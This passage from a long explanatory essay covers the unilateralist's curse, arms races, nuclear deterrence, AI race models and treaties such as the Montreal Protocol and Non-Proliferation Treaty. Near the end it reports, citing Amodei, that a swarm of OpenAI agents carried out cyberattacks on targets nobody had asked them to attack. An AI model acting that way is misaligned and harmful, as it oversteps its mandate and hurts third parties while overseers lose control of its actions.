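Deference has its own difficulties. If everyone follows their own country's laws, the country with the most permissive laws determines whether the step is taken, and the unilateralist's curse reappears among governments. Who should vote is also unclear. Counting only those who can take the step may exclude people who chose not to develop the capability because they thought it dangerous, which would tilt the vote in favour of going ahead. Bostrom and colleagues also imagine five nations that could each carry out a geoengineering project. Four promise to follow a majority vote, while the fifth wants to vote but intends to go ahead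 whatever the result. They see a case for excluding the fifth nation, since it refuses the sacrifice the others make, but excluding it wouldn't stop it from acting.

### Would rational actors fall into the trap?

The curse as first described assumes that each actor follows its own estimate. The essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* objects that rational altruists wouldn't do this. It considers scientists who can each publish a dangerous discovery and who all want the best outcome. If someone else is going to publish, a scientist's choice makes no difference. If nobody else will, all the others must think publishing is harmful, so the scientist is probably wrong to think otherwise and should stay silent.

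But if everyone stayed silent for this reason, their silence would not be evidence of what they believed, and a scientist who favoured publishing would have reason to go ahead. In the stable outcome, each scientist who favours publishing does so only with a certain probability. In the essay's example, fifteen scientists are each right 75 per cent of the time and consider both kinds of mistake equally bad, which makes this probability about 15 per cent. A harmful paper then has a 43 per cent chance of being published, compared with 99 per cent if they all follow their own impressions.

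Adding more scientists would barely change the 43 per cent, so large groups of rational altruists avoid the near certainty of a mistake. But they still do far worse than fifteen scientists who take a majority vote. Those voters would publish a harmful paper less than 2 per cent of the time, though they would also fail to publish a useful one 18 per cent of the time. Individual rationality is therefore a poor substitute for coordination, even among people who share a goal.

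### What people do in experiments

Real people seem to adjust for some of this, but too little. In *It Only Takes One* (2024), Lewis, Allen and colleagues report eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with another 847. In some, elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, and lawyers and judges responded to hypothetical scenarios, while in others members of the public played economic games. The people who could impose an event on the group shared a goal but had different information about whether the event would help. The research does not appear to have been published in a journal yet.

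Lewis and colleagues found two opposing tendencies. People often imposed an event when their own information made it look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, so they sometimes held back even when an event looked desirable. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people imposed events too often. When only a few people could impose an event and they knew the stakes were high, the fear of responsibility reduced this excess.

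Baldava reconstructs one of the games in *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation. One of two boxes contains a reward of one cent or one dollar. Each player receives a private hint about which box holds the reward, along with the probability that the hint is right. The group opens box A unless at least one player chooses box B. Players in larger groups should therefore demand stronger evidence before choosing box B.

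In Baldava's approximation of the data, the best strategy is to require about 75 per cent confidence in a group of three and 97 per cent in a group of fifty. Players in the one-cent game required about 76 per cent in a group of three and only 77 per cent in a group of fifty. When the reward is in box A, simulated groups of three that behave this way would open the wrong box about a fifth of the time, and groups of fifty over 95 per cent of the time. With a dollar at stake, players required roughly four percentage points more confidence. These figures are Baldava's estimates, not results that Lewis and colleagues reported.

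If people barely adjust to the size of the group, telling them about the curse may help less than reducing the number who can act alone. According to Baldava, this reduction is one of Lewis and colleagues' main suggestions. Their results also give some reason to hope that a small group would be more cautious when it knows the stakes are high. But games played for a dollar and hypothetical scenarios are weak evidence of how a government would behave in a crisis.

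### Is unilateral action mostly good?

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but doubts that it matters in most situations. Many cities could afford to start a geoengineering project, but he thinks it very unlikely that one would do so over the objections of the rest of the world. Countries usually deal with such matters through long negotiations, in which they share information and compare their estimates. Other institutions benefit from individual overconfidence. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should usually send it for testing even if it may have side effects, because later stages of drug development check for them. Markets likewise benefit when entrepreneurs try ideas that most people think are worthless.

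These systems work because someone can catch a mistake before it does much harm, or because the failures are small. Armstrong names three areas where society may lack this protection: small risks of extreme harm, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. When researchers made flu viruses more dangerous to study them, they relied mainly on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities, methods designed for ordinary research. There is also little data on extreme risks, so different models can give very different estimates, which makes the curse worse. Technologies that could devastate civilisation may well belong to all three areas, as Armstrong thinks future AI does. His objection is therefore much weaker for them than for everyday innovation.

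A broader objection is that people who acted alone have often been right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape, Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. The essay argues that conformity, loyalty and the punishment of dissent already hold people back too much. It adds that in areas such as weapons technology, the dangers are widely understood and altruists acting alone are at most a small part of the problem.

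Petrov's example, if anything, supports more coordination over nuclear weapons. He helped to stop a possible attack, which is a reason to let more people block a launch. Altruists have also played a part in spreading weapons technology. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first resolved to tell nobody. After war broke out, he told colleagues because he feared that Germany was working on a bomb. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this triggered Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

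Bostrom and colleagues concede that universal conformity might not have had good effects historically. Most people with access to the Pentagon Papers, the secret documents on the Vietnam War that Daniel Ellsberg leaked, presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong. If Ellsberg had followed an imagined vote among those people, he would not have leaked the papers. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that he might have reached a different answer by including the public in the imagined vote. One reader of the essay pointed out that many officials who kept the papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed, so the case may not be one of honest disagreement about the common good.

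Successful dissidents may also be easier to remember than the people who acted alone and did harm. But Bostrom and colleagues' argument holds even if the historical record is accurate. If people in the past were far too deferential for other reasons, the curse may have done good by pushing them closer to the right amount of independence. They think deference has weakened since the Enlightenment, at least in science, where researchers now win prizes for being original and first. The curse may therefore do more harm in science today than ever before.

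Another reader doubted that past experience is a good guide when new technologies can have irreversible effects. A third suggested that people should "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", forming their own judgements but following the group's decisions. If they adopted the group's beliefs as well, they would be more likely to make the same mistakes, and a majority vote would be less reliable.

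## Rivals, races and deterrence

When another actor joins a group of rivals, the others have one more rival to fear or outrun. This may make each of them more dangerous, so the risk can grow faster than the number of actors. Some scholars of international politics argue instead that states with nuclear weapons behave more carefully when their rivals also have them.

### Fear of a surprise attack

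In Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario, neither superpower can rely on being able to retaliate. The early Cold War was somewhat like this, and American war plans then leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis. Most ways of securing retaliation had drawbacks. The United States briefly kept nuclear bombers in the air at all times, which was expensive and made accidents more likely. Hardened silos protected missiles on land, but a country with enough missiles might still be able to destroy the other side's in a first strike. Submarines avoided much of this difficulty because they were hard to find.

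Suppose a government rates suffering a nuclear attack as a loss of 100 and peace as no loss. If it could destroy the other side's weapons by striking first, it might rate doing so as a loss of 10, and would then prefer to strike whenever it put the chance of an enemy attack above 10 per cent. If the enemy could retaliate, striking first might mean a loss of 95, and the government would prefer to wait unless it put that chance above 95 per cent.

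The other government reasons in the same way, so each has to consider how frightened the other is. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players could fall victim to this logic, with small initial chances of attack growing through a "multiplier" effect. In a simple illustration, which is not Schelling's own model, each government has a 1 per cent chance of attacking for its own reasons, plus half the chance it sees of the other attacking. Each government's chance of attacking starts at 1 per cent, rises to 1.5 per cent in response to the other's, then to 1.75, and eventually settles at 2 per cent. If each adds nine-tenths of the other's chance instead of half, they settle at 10 per cent.

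With more rivals, each government has more attackers to fear. Suppose each has a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of attacking for its own reasons, and fear adds a tenth of the combined chance that the others attack. With two governments, the chance settles at 0.11 per cent each, for a total risk of about 0.22 per cent a year. With nine, it settles at 0.5 per cent each, for a total of 4.4 per cent. Nine rivals are about twenty times as dangerous as two, but would be only four and a half times as dangerous without the added fear. With eleven, each government's chance of attacking would keep rising instead of settling.

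A group of *n* actors contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so five actors form 10 pairs and the nine nuclear-armed states form 36. If wars start between pairs, the risk can grow with roughly the square of the number of actors. But many pairs are not rivals. The United States, Britain and France are allies, and none expects a nuclear attack from the others. If Britain and France acted as one, the number of pairs would fall from 36 to 28, but the tension between them and Russia would remain.

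### Two great powers or many?

The political scientists Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer counted the same pairs in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964), and concluded that having more great powers makes the world more stable. A government has limited attention. If it has one rival, it can concentrate on that rival, but if there are eight other powers, it can give each only an eighth on average. Deutsch and Singer argued that two states are unlikely to fight unless each gives the other some minimum share of its attention, so a world with many great powers should have fewer wars.

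In the example of the nine governments, if attention were divided, each would react to the average chance of attack by the others instead of the combined chance, and the total risk would be about 1 per cent a year instead of 4.4 per cent. That is still higher than with two governments, because each of the nine also has its own reasons to attack. The argument about attention seems to fit wars that develop slowly better than a nuclear crisis, when a government may think only about one opponent.

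Kenneth Waltz, another political scientist, argued in 1964 that a world with two great powers is the most stable. He restated the case in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), arguing that states blunder into wars because they misjudge who will fight and how strong the opposing side will be. When there are many powers, alliances shift, which makes both hard to predict. Nine states can divide into two opposing camps in 255 ways, while two can do so in only one.

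The Cold War superpowers also depended little on their allies. In 1978 the Soviet Union accounted for more than 90 per cent of the Warsaw Pact's military spending, and the United States for about 60 per cent of NATO's. Neither would have lost much of its strength if an ally had changed sides, so each could estimate the balance of power fairly well.

These theories cannot be tested cleanly against history. Waltz credits the long peace after 1945 both to the fall in the number of great powers to two and to nuclear weapons, which made war between them look ruinous. These changes came at almost the same time, and there is no comparable period with only one of them, so it is hard to tell how much the number of powers contributed.

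### Does the spread of nuclear weapons keep the peace?

Waltz thought the slow spread of nuclear weapons might make the world more peaceful, even if ten, twelve or eighteen states eventually had them. He did not expect this to create many great powers, because small nuclear forces don't add up to a large one and few states could match a superpower's resources. In terms of the basic risk formula, he accepted that *N* would grow but argued that *p*, the chance that any one state starts a major war, would fall.

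He reasoned that states take more care when war could cost them everything. Britain and France went to war against Russia in 1854 with vague plans, expecting an easy victory. Kennedy and Khrushchev were far more cautious during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A state that can deter attackers by threatening retaliation also has no need to conquer its neighbours' land as a buffer. And nuclear strength is relatively easy to judge. The British battleship *Dreadnought* made older battleships obsolete in 1906, but better missiles on one side do not make the other side's missiles useless.

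This argument depends on weapons that can survive a first strike. Waltz agreed that if each of two countries could destroy the other's forces in one surprise strike, both would have a strong incentive to attack. A nuclear-armed state might also be tempted to destroy a hostile country's arsenal while it was still small. New nuclear states are likely to face both dangers because they begin with few weapons.

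Schelling pointed out in *The strategy of conflict* that the risk of surprise attack can be a reason to have more missiles rather than fewer. Suppose each side needs 20 surviving missiles to retaliate effectively, and a first strike destroys half of the other side's. If both sides have 100, about 50 survive, so neither can attack safely. If both have 20, only about ten survive, too few to retaliate effectively. Reducing the number of weapons can therefore increase the danger even when the number of states stays the same.

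The political scientist Scott Sagan argues against Waltz in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a book they wrote together. Waltz describes what a rational government would do, but Sagan emphasises that military organisations handle the weapons. These organisations follow routines and defend their own interests. They may favour a preventive war, fail to protect their weapons from attack or cause an accident. For example, the United States kept bombers on airborne alert to make deterrence more reliable, but one crashed in Spain in 1966 and another in Greenland in 1968, both with hydrogen bombs on board.

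Arms Control Wonk's blog post *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate an unfair fight because Sagan has to be right only once, while Waltz has to be right every time. Waltz's answer, according to *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a critical review in The National Interest, was that he expected nuclear states that fought each other to use only a few warheads and then quickly step back, a prediction that no two nuclear-armed states have ever tested.

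Even if Waltz is right that nuclear weapons prevent wars, they could still make the devastation of civilisation more likely. Neither world war came close to Bostrom's threshold for devastation, but a large nuclear war might well pass it. If great wars happened every fifty years without nuclear weapons and every thousand years with them, the rarer wars might still be the only ones that could devastate civilisation.

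Statistical studies have not settled whether nuclear weapons prevent even ordinary wars. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) compared pairs of states year by year and found that the odds of war dropped steeply when both had nuclear weapons but rose when only one did. *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Bell and Miller, 2015) noted that earlier work implied nuclear-armed pairs were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. With methods Bell and Miller considered more appropriate, they found no significant difference. Pairs in which only one state had nuclear weapons had more low-level conflicts but not more wars, apparently because states pursue wider interests once they have the bomb.

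Estimates can vary this much because there are so few cases. Today's nine nuclear states have accumulated about 1,600 pair-years, counting each pair once for every year in which both states had nuclear weapons. Researchers usually count one war in that time, the 1999 Kargil conflict between India and Pakistan. If every pair had the same constant chance of war, one war in 1,600 pair-years would be statistically compatible with rates between one war every eight years and one every 1,800 years or so across today's 36 pairs.

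### Racing to be first

Rivals can also endanger everyone by racing to develop a technology first. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States could not pause AI development "because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that such reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they saw falling behind a rival as unacceptable.

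*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a team can make up for weaker capability by taking fewer precautions. When *µ* is large, differences in capability affect the outcome much more than differences in safety.

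The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team rates its own success as 1, a disaster as 0 and a rival's success as 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to the team, so its expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely by *ε*. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

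*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or at full safety if this is above 1. The chance of disaster is then 1 − *µ*/(*en*). The number of teams and their enmity appear only as a product, so halving either one has the same effect.

Armstrong and his co-authors also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 2:

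| What teams know | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In this model, only the winner can cause a disaster, so adding teams raises the risk only by leading each team to take fewer precautions.

Knowing more about capabilities can be dangerous because teams can then see when cutting corners is worthwhile. If everyone can see that two teams are almost level, the leader can take few precautions without falling behind. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low. As an exception, having more teams can then be safer. If enmity is 0.5 and *µ* is 5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams but about 1.3 per cent with five, because at least one of the five will probably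 be skilled enough to win without taking risks.

In more recent models, too, competition tends to increase the danger. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence, which could match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. If the industry's total resources are fixed, splitting them among more firms shifts them towards speed. When there are more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect the technology to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that a firm dropping out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival, so it might as well try to win.

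How much the winner of a race gains can matter more than how many rivals there are. In Gan's scenario, going from three AI companies to two lowers the risk from 75 to 53 per cent. Keeping all three but halving the effect of arriving early on their chances of winning the market would lower it further, to 49 per cent. If arriving early had no effect on those chances, the risk would be 12 per cent, even with three companies deciding separately.

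A race between only two actors can still be dangerous. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that share a risk of disaster whenever AI capabilities exceed a safe level. Advances in safety research raise that level. When neither firm is ahead, both pause if they are slightly above the safe level but race if they are far above it. In one version of the model, they may race even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI.

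The danger also depends on how far apart two rivals are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can use a risky technology immediately or wait until they understand it better. A state that is far behind has little chance of winning even if it cuts corners, so it waits. If it is closer and enmity is high, it may gamble on a dangerous version, and the leader may then take more risks too. In that case the danger falls if the trailing state catches up. An experiment with human players, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), also links unsafe choices to falling behind.

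Stafford and his co-authors also find that safer technology can increase the overall risk. Suppose a state will use a powerful weapon only if the chance of an accident is below 20 per cent. While the chance is 22 per cent, the state uses a weaker version with a 5 per cent risk. If engineers reduce the powerful version's risk to 18 per cent, the state switches to it and the risk rises from 5 to 18 per cent. Further improvements then reduce the risk, but no one is safer than at the start until it falls below 5 per cent.

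All these models assume that being first brings a large advantage. Writers in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, object that the AI race has no finish line and that competitors rapidly copy each other's advances. If so, the reward for speed may be smaller than governments believe, although they will still race if they believe it is large. Competition can also slow companies down. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a company may release a product too early in order to be first, or delay it to learn from its rivals' experiments.

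Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that competition has given AI companies strong incentives to develop better tools for making their systems behave as intended. This is plausible where customers notice the difference. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many of the possible harms would fall on people other than the companies, which weakens the incentive to prevent them. It adds that companies risk losing customers to less cautious competitors if they delay a release for more testing.

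### Which rivals join together?

Reducing the number of rivals can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on which ones merge. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, three teams might have capabilities of 2.0, 1.9 and 1.2, an enmity of 1 and full knowledge of each other's capabilities. The leader's safety level then equals its lead over the runner-up, which is 0.1, so the chance of disaster is 90 per cent. If the top two teams merge and keep a capability of 2.0, the lead grows to 0.8 and the risk falls to 20 per cent. If the two trailing teams merge instead and reach 1.95, the lead shrinks to 0.05 and the risk rises to 95 per cent.

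In the same way, two weak states that would each have given up a race might together become a rival close enough to gamble. An alliance can also make a first strike more attractive to the country it is aimed at. France and Russia were allies before the First World War, so Germany expected to fight both. Its Schlieffen Plan was to defeat France before Russia could mobilise, which gave Germany a reason to attack early in any crisis. Their alliance left fewer independent powers in Europe, but it may have made war more likely.

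Reducing enmity avoids some of these difficulties because it can lower the risk without changing the number of actors. *Beyond Waltz's Nuclear World* rejects fear of nuclear destruction as a permanent basis for international order and argues that nuclear-armed states need to build trust. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two teams that do not care which of them wins take every precaution, however closely matched they are.

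Reducing two rivals to one actor ends the race between them and the fear of surprise attack, but it also removes the threat of retaliation. The only nuclear attacks took place in August 1945, when only the United States had the bomb and Japan could not retaliate in kind. The United States was already fighting a world war, so nobody can say whether a nuclear-armed opponent would have deterred it. The American monopoly lasted until 1949 without another nuclear attack, even though there was still no threat of nuclear retaliation.

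## Agreements among actors that stay separate

Rivals can become safer without merging or giving up any weapons. If each promises not to take some dangerous step, and keeps the promise because the others are watching and would respond, they no longer decide independently. Suppose ten states each have a 0.1 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and an agreement lowers this to 0.03 per cent. Their combined risk falls from about 1 per cent a year to about 0.3 per cent. Three such states would pose the same risk without an agreement, so the effective number of independent actors has fallen from ten to three.

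No court or police force can make a powerful state keep an agreement. The agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it, given what the others will do if it defects. The others must be able to notice a breach and be willing to punish it, and the defector must lose more from the punishment than it gained from the breach.

### When keeping a promise pays

In a simple example, two states have agreed not to build a new weapon. Every year, each decides whether to comply or build in secret. The table shows what a year is worth to each state, depending on what both do.

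| | The other complies | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| It complies | 3 | 0 |
| It builds | 5 | 1 |

If there were only one year, each state would do better by building, whatever the other did. Both would therefore build and receive 1 each, although they could have had 3 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A state can do better by complying when the same choice recurs every year. Suppose each state complies until it catches the other cheating, builds every year from then on, and values next year at 90 per cent of this year. Permanent compliance is then worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 and so on, which adds up to 30. A state that cheats and is caught at once gets 5 in the first year and 1 in every later year, which is worth 14 after the same discounting. If the states valued next year at less than half of this year, cheating would be the better choice.

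Cheating is also more attractive when it is hard to detect, because the cheater keeps receiving 5 until the other state notices. If the chance of discovery is *d* each year, cheating is worth

(5 + 9*d*) / (0.1 + 0.9*d*).

This is less than 30 only if *d* is above 11 per cent. With a 5 per cent chance of discovery, cheating is worth about 38 and the agreement fails.

The more an actor stands to gain by cheating, the higher the chance of discovery must be. If a year of building unopposed were worth 20 instead of 5, inspectors would need a 94 per cent chance each year of catching a cheater. Above 21, even perfect inspection would not be enough. Bostrom's "safe first strike" is an extreme case, since a state that has destroyed its rival faces no later years of punishment.

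False alarms can also end an agreement. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that one state wrongly accuses the other, and the accuser responds by building forever, the agreement will last only 20 years on average. If the states detect cheating quickly, they can deter it with a shorter punishment. A cheater gains 2 in the first year but would lose about 3.4 over two years of retaliation, after which both states could return to compliance.

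### Why the largest agreements may achieve the least

Punishment becomes harder with many parties because retaliation against one defector may hurt everyone else. The economist Scott Barrett studied this problem in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) using two models. In one, some countries join an agreement and the others respond to it. In the other, countries play a repeated game and can use only punishments that they would not prefer to call off and renegotiate. He concluded from both models that when many countries share a resource, agreements can do little to improve on what would happen without cooperation.

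In a simplified example, a hundred countries can each cut pollution at a cost of 100, and each cut benefits every country by 40. If all of them made the cut, each would gain 40 × 100 − 100, or 3,900. But a country that cut alone would lose 60. Two countries cutting together would each lose 20, while three would each gain 20.

An agreement among three countries is therefore stable. If one leaves, the remaining two stop cutting, and the one that left loses its gain of 20. A fourth country has no reason to join, because it already gains 120 without cutting and would gain only 60 on net if it joined. The other 97 countries stay out, and almost all of the possible gain is lost.

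If each cut benefits every country by only 1.1, at least 91 countries must take part for the benefits to exceed the cost, so the stable agreement has 91 members. This agreement is much larger, but each member gains only 0.1, and would gain only 10 if all hundred countries took part. Large coalitions form in this model only when cooperation is barely worthwhile, because otherwise the rest would keep cutting after one country left.

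Eichner and Pethig (2013) report in *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* that no more than three countries sign in a common version of the model, where countries choose how much to cut. But Karp and Simon (2012) show that such results depend on the particular formulas economists chose. Under more general conditions, a coalition can be large even when the potential gains are large. They also find that cheaper cuts can increase membership. In the simplified example, halving the cost instead reduces the coalition from 91 countries to 46, because fewer are needed to break even.

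Another way to attract members is to ask less of them. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2022) assumes that signatories cooperate only partly, and finds that a small coalition can grow into a large one. The resulting agreement may have many members but require little of each. This matters less if large countries join. Kolstad (2014) finds that coalitions of large countries achieve more than coalitions of small ones, although a country's size doesn't affect its incentive to join.

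The number of countries that must take part also depends on the danger. Bostrom notes that in his "worse global warming" scenario, emissions take time to build up, governments can penalise polluters afterwards, and it is tolerable if a few escape punishment. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, every state would have to control its laboratories. An agreement among 95 per cent of states might solve the climate problem but leave everyone exposed to the pathogen.

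### The Montreal Protocol

People all over the world used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and aerosol cans, and no single user did noticeable damage. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987. It initially required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs. Later amendments required them to stop almost entirely by 1996, and developing countries to do the same by 2010. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the protocol.

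A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and one of them, DuPont, made about a quarter, so governments did not have to persuade every refrigerator owner. The companies could develop substitutes at a bearable cost, and richer countries paid into a fund that helped poorer ones switch. The United States also expected to gain far more from protecting the ozone layer than it would spend.

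The protocol also made it costly to stay out. Members banned trade with non-members in CFCs, and later in some products that contained them. Such a ban can change the incentives in the earlier example, where a hundred countries each gain 1.1 from every cut. Suppose the ban costs a country 2 for every trading partner it loses. Once 75 of the other 99 countries have joined, an outsider loses more by staying out than by paying for the cut and losing trade with the remaining outsiders. The remaining countries therefore want to join, and once they have, none wants to leave.

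Below 75, however, a country does better to stay out. The countries then have to reach the tipping point together, which is usually easier than making each act against its own interest. Barrett (2016), in *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation*, argues that states struggle to enforce cooperation but find it relatively easy to coordinate. The Montreal Protocol helped them coordinate because it could take effect only after countries accounting for at least two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it.

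Breaches can be detected because CFCs end up in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although official production was close to zero. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese government acted against illegal producers.

Every government could still allow companies to make CFCs, but hardly any now decides this independently of the others, so the number of independent actors has fallen. Cheap substitutes and the American interest in a ban helped, and nobody can be sure how much the trade measures added. Bostrom imagines a world in which CFCs were useful to industry on a far greater scale and had dramatic delayed effects on the climate. A ban would then have cost much more, and governments might have resisted it for as long as they have resisted deep cuts in fossil fuels. Under the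 Paris Agreement of 2015, countries choose their own emissions targets and face no penalty for missing them, and the United States has left the agreement twice.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the thought that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 kept their weapons but promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

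By 1975 there were six or seven nuclear powers, depending on whether one counts India, which had tested a device in 1974. There are nine now. With the 1 per cent yearly chance per state used in an earlier example, twenty nuclear powers would create about twice the risk that nine do, unless Waltz is right that the spread of nuclear weapons makes states more careful.

The number of independent actors with nuclear weapons has therefore more than doubled since Kennedy's forecast, though it would probably have risen further without the treaty. A state is more willing to give up the bomb if it can see that its neighbours have done the same, and inspections help reassure it. South Africa built six nuclear weapons, then dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991.

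Kennedy's figures are a poor measure of how much the treaty achieved. He was describing what might happen if efforts to stop the spread failed, and some of the countries people worried about may never have built a bomb anyway. Others relied on American protection, and in the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan hard to abandon their programmes. Bostrom gives treaties and other efforts against proliferation only part of the credit for the low number of nuclear states.

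Determined states have also avoided the treaty's limits. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors, who discovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Any party may leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

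The treaty limits how many states acquire nuclear weapons, but it leaves those that already have them about as independent as before. It does not require any of them to get anyone else's consent before launching.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Nearly every state has joined, but the convention has no inspection system. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where a permanent member can veto action against itself.

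The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme at about the same time as it helped to draft the convention. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the United States could not prove otherwise. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

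In the two-state example, cheating stops being worthwhile once the yearly chance of discovery exceeds 11 per cent. At that rate, a cheater is discovered after about nine years on average. The Soviet programme operated for 14 years between the start of the convention and Pasechnik's defection. Even after he defected, the American and British governments mainly pressed Moscow in private because they wanted to preserve good relations with Mikhail Gorbachev. Discovery therefore did not bring the punishment that the theory requires.

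Secrecy also prevented honest parties from proving they were honest. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. But Ken Alibek, a senior Soviet scientist who defected in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues believed it continued in secret, which gave them a reason to keep going. Negotiators later spent years on a system of inspections, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheaters and would expose commercial and defence secrets.

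The number of states that could independently decide to build biological weapons therefore fell much less than the membership list suggests. Governments that had already lost interest in such weapons found the convention easiest to accept, much as Barrett's large coalitions form where members have little to gain or lose. The convention probably did strengthen the taboo against biological weapons, which may have discouraged other states from starting programmes.

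Individuals pose a further problem, because a state can obey the convention and still guard its laboratories badly. Bostrom points out that countries do not coordinate their rules on who may handle dangerous pathogens, so a malicious person could look for the country with the weakest rules.

### Is there enough time to negotiate?

Even a good agreement is useless if it comes too late. People need time to explain why it is necessary, answer objections, settle the terms and build institutions to carry it out. Bostrom observes that a few reluctant states or domestic opponents can delay this process for decades. By the time one country is ready to join, another that had agreed may have changed its mind.

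The warning may be much shorter, as a vulnerability might become obvious to everyone only shortly before the world needs protection from it. Bostrom adds that the warning could even come after protection is needed. People may deny the danger until it is too late, or the few who understand it may be unable to explain it without revealing how to cause the catastrophe.

Even a serious threat may not make governments move faster. Bostrom gives the example of the Cold War, when all sides accepted that nuclear annihilation was possible. Eliminating all or most nuclear weapons would have greatly reduced the danger and saved more than ten trillion dollars, but several decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. An even more dangerous technology might strengthen the will to cooperate, but it might also increase the temptation to cheat.

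The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the first warning, and industrial countries needed about nine more to end most of their CFC production. Ozone depletion was slow enough to allow this, but "easy nukes" would not leave that much time. Governments can sometimes act quickly, though, when most of the work is already done. In 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators settled the treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water in less than two weeks, after about five years of unsuccessful talks. This supports Bostrom's case for building ways to cooperate before anyone knows exactly which danger will require them.

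Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while political institutions move far more slowly.

### Attempts to slow the AI race in 2026

In 2026 companies and governments began trying to coordinate the development of the most capable AI systems. A July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, gave these efforts their name. In September, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He argued that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce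 the risk of something going seriously wrong.

Amodei proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and he wanted democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

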